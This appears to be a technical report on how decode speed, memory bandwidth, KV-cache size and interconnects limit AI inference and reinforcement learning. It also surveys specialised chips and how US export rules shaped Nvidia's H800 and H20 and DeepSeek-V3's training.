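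OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the best US high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, solved 12 per cent of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74 per cent with a single attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 per cent, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 per cent. Taking the most common of 64 answers helped GPT-4o much less, raising its score from 9 to 13 per cent in the detailed table in OpenAI's post.

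Answers have become much longer as a result. In Epoch AI's benchmark runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that count by 10 to 20. OpenAI's accuracy charts for gpt-oss, an open model with three levels of reasoning effort, cover answers from about 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. At 80 tokens per second, the speed for a single Llama user in the earlier example, 32,000 tokens would take almost seven minutes.

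More recent tests allow far more tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six models with token budgets well above those evaluators normally set. The newest model was from March 2026. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

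| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

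The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 8.3 points when the models got no feedback. The gains in software were small partly because the usual budgets are already generous.

These budgets also count input tokens. Because an agent resends its history with every request, much of a ten-million-token budget is probably text the model reads rather than writes.

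### Reinforcement learning

Ordinary training uses existing text, but in the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, the model has to generate its own training data. It writes several attempts at each problem in a batch, and a checker scores them, for example by comparing each final answer with the correct one. In a common method called GRPO, the trainer takes each attempt's score, subtracts the average score for the same problem, and divides by the standard deviation. It then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. If all the attempts at a problem get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, although generating them took just as much computation. After each update, the model writes new attempts with the new weights.

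Engineers call the generation phase the rollout, and several groups have measured how much of each training step it takes:

- Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49 per cent with fairly short answers and 58 per cent with long chains of thought. They cite earlier figures of about 70, 85 and over 90 per cent.
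- *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports 58 to 71 per cent for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, with a mean of 64.
- *Taming the Long-Tail* (2025) gives about 85 per cent.
- *SortedRL* (2026) gives up to 70 per cent of computing resources when answers can be 16,000 tokens long, and names HBM bandwidth as the main limit on generation.

Operation counts understate the share of time spent on generation. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, so generation accounts for roughly a quarter of the arithmetic. If it takes 64 per cent of the time, the chips do arithmetic less than a fifth as fast during generation as during the rest of the step. Doubling the speed of generation would then let the developer complete 1.47 times as many steps in the same time, compared with 1.22 times as many from doubling the speed of everything else.

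Slow memory is only part of the reason. In the Qwen run, half of the answers were complete after 13 seconds and 99 per cent after 30, but the last ones took 88. So for two thirds of the rollout, the chips were working on at most one per cent of the answers. With so few answers left in the batch, the time to read the weights and the fixed delays at each step hardly depended on how many remained.

Developers can fill the idle time by starting the next rollout or the weight update before the last answers arrive. Some of the training data then comes from an older version of the model, which can distort the update if that version is too far behind. The shares above come from systems that wait for every answer, so they overstate the delay in systems that don't. They also come mostly from academic and open models, and the leading laboratories may do better.

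### How laboratories divide their compute

A released model's final training run accounts for a small part of a laboratory's spending on research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 9.6 per cent of it on final training runs. They estimate the share at 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published accounts when they went public. MiniMax's share would be about 12 per cent without its video models.

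The rest goes to experiments, models that the companies never release, and synthetic data, which is model-generated text used to train other models. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning experiments both need decode, but none of the three companies says how much decode they use. The figures cover research only, so they exclude serving customers. The 9.6 per cent therefore shows that the largest training runs are a poor guide to how a laboratory uses its chips, but it does not mean that the other 90 per cent is decode.

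To convert operations into dollars, Denain and Wu assumed that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, they assumed 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. On either assumption, an operation costs considerably more in reinforcement learning, so two training runs with the same FLOP count can need very different numbers of chips.

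### One long attempt or many short ones

A developer can use a token budget for one long chain of thought or divide it among independent attempts. Single-user decode speed limits how fast the chain can run, but independent attempts can share a batch. With short contexts, the eight chips in the Llama example could generate 32 attempts in almost the same time as one.

A busy service can batch one customer's long chain of reasoning with other customers' requests, so serial reasoning does not have to leave the arithmetic units idle. But the customer waits for the whole chain, so speed becomes more valuable, which favours smaller batches.

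McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42 to 61 per cent. On FrontierMath, the rate rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent, and three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts. Across all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting. The comparison overstates the benefit of splitting, because in practice someone has to recognise which of the ten answers is right, which is easy for a computer-checked proof but hard for an open question in medicine.

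For tasks with no final correct answer, such as making a program faster, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, use a neat benchmark based on chance. Suppose one group makes n independent attempts and another makes m, all equally good on average. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first group has it with probability n/(n + m), or odds of n to m. On the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings, a difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The first group's advantage is therefore

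Elo difference = 400 × log₁₀(n/m)

so ten times as many attempts are worth 400 points on any task. An agent that gains more than 400 points from a tenfold budget is making good use of its earlier work. If it gains less, it would do better to start again.

Liu and colleagues gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 problems. At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. By the largest budgets, every agent's average gain across the problems had fallen below that rate. On a packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, which corresponds to winning about 82 per cent of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points.

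Parallel attempts help on very long tasks, but only after each attempt has worked through a fairly long sequence of steps. Faster decode for a single user therefore still shortens the time to a good result, even when a developer can run as many attempts in parallel as it likes.

### Agents and long contexts

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a short instruction, such as a command to run a test. A program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model with the whole history so far. The input of each request therefore keeps growing while the output stays short.

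*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark that replays 393 coding sessions recorded at SemiAnalysis. The table compares the benchmark's median request with two figures from Epoch AI, one of which is for OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models.

| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Input per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on OpenRouter | 6,000 | 800 | 7.5 |
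| Coding agent, as modelled by Epoch AI | 25,000 | 1,000 | 25 |
| AgentX median | 142,000 | 444 | 320 |

The last row may not be typical, because SemiAnalysis's staff are heavy users and other coding tools add less text to each request. However, the basic pattern follows from how the loop works.

Most of each request's input repeats the previous request, and in AgentX the system can read more than 95 per cent of it from the KV cache. The median request still has about 7,000 new input tokens to process, 16 times as many as the model writes. Agents therefore need prefill even with very good caching.

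The Kimi K2.6 example shows roughly how caching changes the balance between arithmetic and memory. At peak speeds, processing 128,000 input tokens from scratch and writing 1,000 takes about 90 milliseconds of arithmetic and 8 of cache reads per request. If the rack already has the cache for the first 95 per cent of the input, total arithmetic falls to around 11 milliseconds, while the cache reads stay at 8. The remaining tokens still have to attend to everything before them, so they need about a tenth of the original attention arithmetic (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975). At the efficiencies that Epoch AI fitted to real servers, the cached request takes 17 milliseconds of arithmetic and 26 of memory reads. With only 444 output tokens, the two are nearly equal, at about 14 and 12. Caching makes memory bandwidth matter much more for agents, but arithmetic speed still matters for a model with compressed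 attention.

Memory capacity becomes more important too. At Kimi's cache size, a session with 142,000 tokens needs about 5 gigabytes. For Llama 3 405B, with one byte per stored number as in the earlier example, it would need about 37 gigabytes. The eight chips in that example have 363 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for nine such sessions. The cache also has to be kept somewhere while the agent waits for its tools, typically for about four seconds between requests. About 44 per cent of the AgentX sessions start subagents, which work on parts of the task with their own contexts and fill memory in bursts.

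Adding HBM can increase cache space by a larger percentage than total memory, because the model's weights take up the same space regardless. Nvidia's B300 has 50 per cent more HBM than the B200, but in tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro it had room for about twice as much cache (43 million tokens instead of 22 million). With 384 sessions running, the B300 system read 91 per cent of the input from cache in HBM. With about half as many sessions, the B200 system read only 73 per cent from HBM and almost 20 per cent from the host computer's ordinary memory.

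Such transfers are slow compared with HBM, but usually faster than recomputing the cache. In one of AMD's tests, reloading a 32,000-token cache from the host took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took 2.5 seconds. Agents thus replace some arithmetic with transfers between different kinds of memory. Buying more GPUs would make room for the caches, but Zhao and Liu point out that it would also add arithmetic units that decode will leave idle.

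### Demand for tokens

Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a fixed model grows 3.4-fold. It bases the tenfold figure on Google's reported token counts and on the newsletter Exponential View's estimate for all providers worldwide, which totals around 5 billion tokens a second.

Both series count tokens that companies have served, and that number can't grow faster than hardware capacity for long unless each token takes less hardware time to produce. Some of the growth must therefore come from spare capacity, better software or smaller models. Epoch AI says it doesn't know the size of the models, and that changes in price and context length also affect the totals.

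Token counts are harder to interpret for agents, because each request includes the session's history again. If the context grows steadily, doubling the number of requests doubles the output tokens but roughly quadruples the input tokens. Total tokens can therefore grow much faster than the amount of decoding.

The same problem affects Epoch AI's other estimate, which starts from the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million a day each. Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for every output token, which gives about a million output tokens per employee per day. At the AgentX ratio, the figure would be about 73,000. Epoch AI estimates that the world's software engineers could demand 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The lower end uses the Meta figure, so it could be more than ten times too high. Demand is clearly growing fast, but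 the tenfold rate does not measure growth in decode.

### How far capability depends on decode

The gains from extra tokens are roughly logarithmic. Each doubling of the token budget added about 3.5 points on FrontierMath and about 1.9 on Humanity's Last Exam. AISI found the same pattern in cybersecurity tasks, where each doubling raised the success rate by a roughly constant amount. If a new chip halved the cost of decode, a developer who spent the savings on more tokens would gain a few points on the benchmarks where extra tokens help most and almost nothing on the others.

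An agent can also fail a task because its token budget is too small. AISI compared how long 289 software and cybersecurity tasks take a human with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. Tasks that take humans longer generally required more tokens, so cheaper tokens may matter most for work that takes people days. Better models partly offset this need for more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that on four of six benchmarks, newer models used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve, although most of their progress came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

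Overall progress has been faster since o1 was released. The highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models showed a one-off jump and improved two to three times as fast on three measures, but found no acceleration on a fourth. Epoch AI could not separate the causes, because longer chains of thought, more inference compute and heavier reinforcement learning all arrived within a few months. All three rely on decode, but a better training method could have produced part of the gain without more tokens.

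Slow decode delays a single answer but does not lower its quality, since the same model with the same number of tokens does equally well on any chip. Hardware affects capability by determining how many tokens a developer can afford and can generate in the time available. In reinforcement learning, slow generation means fewer training steps before a release. This may matter more, because every later user benefits from what the model learned. But OpenAI's charts for o1 put training compute on a logarithmic scale too, so doubling decode speed during training would probably improve capability only modestly.

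## Ways to get round slow memory and slow links

Engineers have many ways to reduce the effect of slow memory, but most of them move the limit somewhere else, usually to memory capacity, delay or arithmetic speed. A method removes a limit only if it reduces the bytes or messages the model needs per token without a matching increase in something else.

### Fewer bytes per token

Storing the weights in fewer bits comes closest to removing a limit. If the operator in the Llama 3 405B example went from 8 bits to 4, the eight chips would read the weights in 6.3 milliseconds instead of 12.7. They would also have room for 34 users at 64,000 tokens instead of 22, and the amount of arithmetic would not increase. Some accuracy is lost, though Patel and Singh list methods that reach 3 or 4 bits per weight with little loss. Intermediate results are harder to store in fewer bits. In models above about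 7 billion weights, a few of these results are around a hundred times larger than the rest, and a scale coarse enough to fit them is too coarse to represent the others precisely. Most of the possible gain from using fewer bits has already been achieved.

The KV cache has more room to shrink. Its size follows from the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

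The 2 is there because the model stores both keys and values. A head is one of several units that do the attention calculation in parallel, and in the original design each head has its own keys and values. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers with 128 heads each, and each key or value has 128 numbers, so the original design would store 4.1 million numbers (2 × 126 × 128 × 128) for every token. Meta instead used grouped-query attention, in which 16 heads share one set of keys and values. Multi-query attention shares one set among all the heads. The table assumes one byte per number.

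| Model and design | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, if every head had its own set | 4.1 MB | 413 GB |
| Llama 3 405B as built, with 8 shared sets | 258 kB | 26 GB |
| Llama 3 405B, if all heads shared one set | 32 kB | 3.2 GB |
| Kimi K2.6, with latent attention | 35 kB | 3.5 GB |

With the original multi-head attention, one user's key-value cache would take up more memory than the model's weights. Multi-query attention lowers the model's quality somewhat, while grouped-query attention preserves most of it.

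Kimi's multi-head latent attention stores one compressed list per layer, from which the model could rebuild the keys and values for every head. Rebuilding them at every step would be wasteful, so engineers merge the rebuilding matrices into neighbouring matrices in advance. Each head then works directly on the compressed list, so it handles about 512 numbers instead of 128. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly quadruples the arithmetic of attention. Latent attention therefore reads less from memory but does more arithmetic. This is worthwhile on a GB200 rack, because even the increased arithmetic takes less time than reading the small cache.

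Other designs stop most of the model from reading the whole context. Tschand, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, describe three that recent models use:

- Gemma 4 31B has a sliding window. In 50 of its 60 layers, each token can attend only to the last 1,024 tokens.
- Nemotron 3 Ultra replaces attention in most layers with a summary of fixed size, which it updates after each token. Only 12 of its 108 layers keep a full cache.
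- GLM-5.2 scans a compressed index of the whole context, picks 2,048 entries and attends to those.

None of these methods entirely stops memory demands from growing with context. At 100,000 tokens, Gemma reads slightly less than a fifth of what it would if all its layers used full attention (assuming equally wide caches), and its ten full-attention layers account for nearly all of those reads. GLM's method saves bandwidth but little memory capacity, because the system has to keep every entry in case the model selects it later.

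Mixture-of-experts models need less arithmetic but more memory capacity, and their crossover batch is very high. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) puts it at about 4,700 users for DeepSeek-R1 on H100s, and estimates that an eight-GPU server could hold at most 2,200 users with 32,000 tokens each. The second figure looks about ten times too high, because the weights take up 400 gigabytes and leave 240, enough for some 210 caches of Kimi's size. DeepSeek gets round this capacity limit by spreading the experts over 144 GPUs, which raises utilisation to between 20 and 25 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent in a single-server measurement that the paper cites.

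### Putting idle arithmetic to work

Speculative decoding uses spare arithmetic to save memory reads. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, which takes hardly longer than producing one token when memory is the limit. The large model keeps the guesses that match its own choices, up to the first mistake, and then adds one token itself. If each guess is right with probability a, independently of the others, a draft of k tokens yields on average

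1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ tokens per pass.

With four guesses that are each right 80 per cent of the time, the large model produces 3.4 tokens on average each time it reads its weights, but does the arithmetic for five. This is close to the threefold gain in decode that Epoch AI gives for a fixed batch size. Because prefill gains nothing, Epoch AI estimates that total output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.

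If arithmetic is already the limit, speculative decoding reduces output, since doing the arithmetic for five tokens to get 3.4 would cut output by about a third. *SpecSearch* (Yildirim, Zeyrek and Chen, 2026) measured both gains and losses with one draft model on an RTX 5090, a gaming GPU. Output rose to 3.5 times its normal level with few simultaneous requests, but fell to 0.76 times with many requests and short responses. *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025) notes that the amount of idle arithmetic capacity limits the gain from any such method.

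With long contexts, attention can remain limited by memory bandwidth even in large batches. *Accelerating Large-Scale Reasoning Model Inference with Sparse Self-Speculative Decoding* (2025) therefore targets cache reads in models with long outputs.

Chunked prefill also uses idle arithmetic units, but *RAPID-Serve* (Masood, Gaur and Jayasena, 2026) points out that it makes each decode step longer, so everyone's tokens arrive more slowly. The alternative is to run prefill and decode on separate machines and send the finished cache from one to the other. The transfer adds little delay. Kimi's cache for an 8,000-token prompt is 280 megabytes, which takes under 6 milliseconds to send at 50 gigabytes per second, the speed of one H100's link to other servers. Sending Llama 3 405B's cache for 128,000 tokens over eight such links takes about 80 milliseconds, while the prefill itself takes several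 seconds.

Keeping the two groups of machines in balance is harder. Doubleword's *The case for disaggregated LLM serving* calculates the right share of GPUs for prefill as a request's prefill time divided by its total GPU time. Suppose a request takes one second of prefill and three of decode, and an operator with 100 GPUs assigns 25 to prefill. If prompts then double in length and prefill takes two seconds, the 25 GPUs can handle only 12.5 requests per second, and half of the decode GPUs are idle. A 40:60 split would handle 20 requests per second.

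These methods can be used together. Nvidia's *Kimi-K2.6*, a set of tested instructions for serving the model of that name, combines 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache, speculative decoding and storage of idle caches in the host computer's memory. On four B200s, each user gets about 50 tokens per second.

### Different chips for prefill and decode

Once the phases run on separate machines, each phase can use a different chip. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) measured prefill on an A100 and found that about 97 per cent of the memory bandwidth was idle with 4,000-token prompts. A prefill chip could therefore use GDDR, the cheaper memory found in gaming cards. Nvidia announced such a chip, Rubin CPX, in September 2025. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025) argued in *Another Giant Leap* that separate serving could reach its full potential only with such hardware.

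*SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of separate chips for prefill and decode, starting from a model of the H100. Halving the H100's arithmetic capacity slowed decode by 22 per cent, and removing 40 per cent of its memory bandwidth slowed prefill by 17 per cent. The redesigned decode chip kept 97 per cent of the H100's decode speed with a 28 per cent lower power rating. The prefill chip was 8 per cent faster than the H100 and cost 52 per cent less. Clusters built from both chips cost 19 to 41 per cent less for the same performance, and because either chip could run either phase, most of that saving remained when the models and traffic changed. The tests that motivated the designs used BLOOM, an older dense model, with only 1,024 tokens of context.

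Yuan and Long argue for a more radical design, with little arithmetic, a lot of ordinary DDR5 memory and deliberately modest bandwidth. It needs no HBM, which is in short supply. They consider a second ratio alongside the ridge point, arithmetic speed per gigabyte of memory. A model's size fixes how many gigabytes buyers need, so this ratio determines how much arithmetic they get with that memory, whether or not they want it.

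The paper focuses on one commercial product, Skymizer's HTX-301. A $28,000 server with sixteen of these chips would serve DeepSeek-R1 to two users at 20 tokens per second each, for about $12 per million tokens. Yuan and Long estimate $21 for an eight-GPU H100 server with sixteen users, but only $0.26 for a cluster of 96 GPUs with thousands of users. The design therefore suits an office with a few users far better than a large AI company, and the paper concedes the large-company market. The server is also very slow at prefill. Its sixteen chips have a combined peak of 59 trillion operations per second, so reading an 8,000-token prompt would take at least ten seconds.

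There are good arguments against the general case for decode chips with less arithmetic. Speculative decoding needs spare arithmetic, so a chip without any would lose much of the gain from it. Large batches need arithmetic too. *The New LLM Bottleneck* (2025) argues that newer model designs allow batches large enough to use an ordinary accelerator well. *LIMINAL* (2025) finds that DeepSeek V3 reaches the arithmetic limit with large batches and short contexts on all three DRAM-based designs it models.

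Google has taken a middle course by splitting its eighth TPU generation into a training chip, the 8t, and an inference chip, the 8i. The specifications below come from Tom's Hardware, and the crossover batch assumes 4-bit weights and arithmetic.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic (quadrillion operations/s) | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.5 | 8.6 |
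| On-chip memory (MB) | 128 | 384 |
| Crossover batch (tokens) | 483 | 294 |

The 8i has a fifth less arithmetic speed than the 8t and a third more memory bandwidth, but its crossover batch is still almost the same as the H100's 295. Google has therefore reversed a few years of growth in arithmetic speed relative to bandwidth, but hasn't built the lean chip that Yuan and Long want. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026), the first systems were expected to be running later in 2026.

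### Keeping the weights on the chip

Instead of HBM, Groq and Cerebras use on-chip SRAM, which is fast but takes up a lot of silicon. Yuan and Long estimate that DeepSeek-R1 in 4 bits would need about 1,700 of Groq's older chips or nine of Cerebras's wafers just to hold the weights. Ma and Patterson note that both companies later had to add external memory.

Nvidia now sells Groq's technology as an addition to its own GPUs. Its Groq 3 LPX rack has 256 chips, each with 500 megabytes of SRAM and 150 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The rack went into full production in August 2026, and Nvidia named the cloud company Nebius as the first to adopt it. The chip's ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth is much lower than a GPU's. According to Tschand and colleagues, its ridge point, where the limit shifts from bandwidth to arithmetic, is 8.2 operations per byte, compared with 758 for Nvidia's new Rubin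 GPU. With 8-bit weights, the chip reaches that point at a batch of about four tokens.

In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the rack ran Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context at 3,431 tokens per second, or about 290 microseconds per token. If all the chips read in parallel, the rack could read the model's 31 gigabytes of weights in less than one microsecond. Memory bandwidth therefore no longer limits the speed, and most of the time must go on exchanges between chips and on sequential steps. To shorten the exchanges, Nvidia's compiler schedules every transfer in advance, to the exact clock cycle, so the chips do not have to coordinate their use of the links.

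Speed was almost the same with 10,000 tokens of context, which Nvidia attributes to the rack's design. However, Gemma is an easy test because most of its layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens.

Memory capacity remains the main weakness. A rack has 128 gigabytes of SRAM, so the weights of DeepSeek-R1 alone would fill more than three racks. For large models, Nvidia proposes keeping attention and the cache on GPUs and moving only the feed-forward layers, which include the experts, to the LPX. Data then has to travel from the GPUs to the LPX and back in each layer. With 126 layers and an assumed 1.5 microseconds per crossing, that would add almost 0.4 milliseconds per token, more than the total time per token in the Gemma test. Tschand and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, propose also moving the layers with limited attention to reduce the number of crossings. In their modelling,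 the top speed per user is 1.2 to 1.5 times that of the best alternative.

Generating tokens faster for each user makes the hardware less efficient. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports from the Hot Chips conference that adding LPX racks raises speed per user up to fivefold, but that total output per watt falls as more of the work moves to them. Software may provide a cheaper alternative to these racks. SemiAnalysis describes TileRT, a decode program for ordinary GPUs that prioritizes low delay. Xiaomi and Z.ai already use it for the fast versions of their models.

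### Denser and closer memory

HBM is still getting faster. A stack of HBM3 delivered 819 gigabytes per second in 2022, and HBM4, which arrived in 2026, delivers about 2,000. Rubin has 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, according to 3DTested, or 2.75 times as much as the B200. But Nvidia increased arithmetic speed even more. Rubin's ridge point implies a crossover batch of about 380 tokens with 8-bit weights, up from about 280 on the B200, so the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, which stopped widening with Blackwell, is widening again.

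The space beside a processor limits how much HBM can be added. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, explain that each stack needs over a thousand wires to the processor and must sit directly beside it, along two of its four edges. Taller stacks add capacity but are harder to make. If 99 per cent of the bonds between layers succeed, 93 per cent of eight-layer stacks work, but only 86 per cent of sixteen-layer ones. They observe that extra memory rarely stays spare for long, because developers build larger models to fill it.

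Flash, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, is much denser. SanDisk and SK Hynix have defined a standard for high-bandwidth flash, which stacks it in the same way as HBM. Ma and Patterson give rough figures for one stack of each:

| | HBM4 | High-bandwidth flash |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 48 GB | 512 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| Time to read everything once | 29 ms | 313 ms |
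| Delay per read | under 0.1 µs | over 1 µs |
| Power | 40 W | under 80 W |

Flash removes the capacity limit but not the bandwidth limit. A dense model that filled the stack would produce about three tokens per second for each user. A mixture-of-experts model that reads a twentieth of its weights per token could produce about 60 for a single user, but a large batch would again require reading nearly all the weights. Flash also wears out with repeated writing, so the KV cache would have to stay in HBM. SK Hynix reports up to 2.69 times the output per watt for a proposed design that combines flash and HBM, according to *ThAME* (Dhingra, Pal and colleagues, 2026).

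More ambitious proposals move the arithmetic closer to the memory. Fetching a 64-bit number from off-chip memory takes hundreds of times as much energy as an operation on it, so shortening the distance saves power as well as time. Ma and Patterson distinguish two approaches. Processing in memory puts small processors on the memory chips and gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, but programmers have to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. Processing near memory uses separate chips close to the memory. It gives 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt and allows pieces of 16 to 32 gigabytes, so Ma and Patterson prefer it for data centres.

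3D stacking, one form of processing near memory, puts the memory directly above or below the processor, so connections can cover the whole surface instead of just the edges. This addresses the bandwidth limit more directly than anything else on the list. However, a stack is harder to cool because it has less surface area. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor slowly, which would suit decode but not prefill.

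### Larger groups and shorter delays

Larger scale-up groups are already common. A group of 72 GPUs combines the memory and bandwidth of all its chips, so it can hold a big mixture-of-experts model along with many users' caches. For a single user, though, delay eventually becomes the limit as groups grow.

Network designers can shorten the delay by reducing the number of hops. In a TPU 8t system, as in earlier TPUs, each chip connects only to its neighbours. The 8i has a flatter network that cuts the longest route among about a thousand chips from 16 hops to 7, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. Nvidia's switches can also add up partial results in transit, so the chips exchange less data.

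Optical links carry data as light, which allows high bandwidth over longer distances than copper. Google already connects its TPUs optically across whole pods, and Nvidia's Rubin generation includes a switch with the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip. Optics let chips work together over a larger area but cannot eliminate delay, because light takes about half a microsecond to travel through 100 metres of fibre.

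For training, the bandwidth between servers matters more, and links have so far sped up less than the chips they connect. Nvidia's latest network cards give each Rubin GPU up to 200 gigabytes per second, four times the H100's 50, while the GPU's 8-bit arithmetic is more than eight times as fast. With 8-bit arithmetic and 16-bit gradients on Rubin GPUs, each replica needs about 56,000 tokens per batch to keep gradient exchange from becoming the limit, compared with 26,000 on H100s. Low-communication training remains the main way to reduce that requirement without faster links.

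## Evidence from export-limited chips

US export rules are a rough test of how much each hardware quantity matters. Since 2022 they have stopped American companies from selling their best AI chips to China, and Nvidia has twice designed a chip for Chinese buyers by reducing mainly the quantities that the rules restricted at the time. The H800 has slower links between chips than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed for AI. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed and slightly more memory bandwidth.

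### How the rules shaped the chips

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), or BIS, an office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first version of the controls, which created a category for advanced computing chips. BIS said that China was using such chips in weapons design and surveillance. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's overview, explains that a chip fell into the category only if it passed an arithmetic threshold and its links could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Traffic to memory did not count toward this figure. The H800's links carry 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could leave the chip's arithmetic speed unchanged.

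A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced these criteria with simpler ones. According to Export Compliance Daily, the bureau wanted to cover chips that fell below the old limits but were still useful for training. The new measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence. According to the technical notes reproduced by Gomsa (2026), that equals 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit ones. The H800's TPP was about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

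Chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 also face controls unless their silicon area is very large relative to their TPP. The H20's TPP is about 2,300, just below that range. The 2023 rule no longer limited link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 links as fast as the H100's.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 990 | 990 | about 145 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
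| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| NVLink bandwidth, both directions (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 15,800 | about 2,300 |
| Crossover batch (tokens) | 295 | 295 | about 36 |

The H20's arithmetic speed in this table follows from Epoch AI's sales estimates, which count nearly seven H20s as one H100. The H20's memory bandwidth comes from *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026).

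### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team designed the model and its software around the slow links between the chips.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism when training V3 because the H800's slow links made it inefficient. By a rough calculation, if eight H800s had shared each layer, the arithmetic for one token would have taken about 0.46 microseconds per layer at peak 16-bit speed, and exchanging data between the chips would have taken about 0.50. With an H100's links, the exchanges would have taken 0.22 microseconds. DeepSeek instead used pipeline and expert parallelism, scheduled so that the chips computed on one group of tokens while sending another to its experts.

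Expert parallelism has its own traffic problem. V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts in a layer (plus one that all tokens share), and in the paper's example the experts sit on eight servers. In the worst case, a token must cross the InfiniBand network to all eight. Each H800 gets about 40 gigabytes per second from that network in practice, and about 160 from NVLink inside the server. DeepSeek therefore sends a token to each server only once, then forwards it over NVLink to the right chips. It also changed the model to limit each token to experts on at most four servers, which halves the worst-case network traffic.

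The team also sends tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers but returns the results in 16 bits to protect accuracy. A more compact format for the results worked in tests on smaller models, but the team dropped it because converting the numbers could have increased communication time by 50 to 100 per cent.

These workarounds use up arithmetic capacity. During training, up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks handle communication instead of the model's own calculations. Using all 20 for those calculations would speed up the arithmetic by at most 18 per cent, and an H100 would also need some of its blocks for communication.

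According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the main training phase used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. Each chip averaged around 386 trillion operations per second if each token took 250 billion operations, as Zhao and colleagues calculate. That is 39 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak, close to the 41 per cent that Meta reached with Llama 3 on full H100s.

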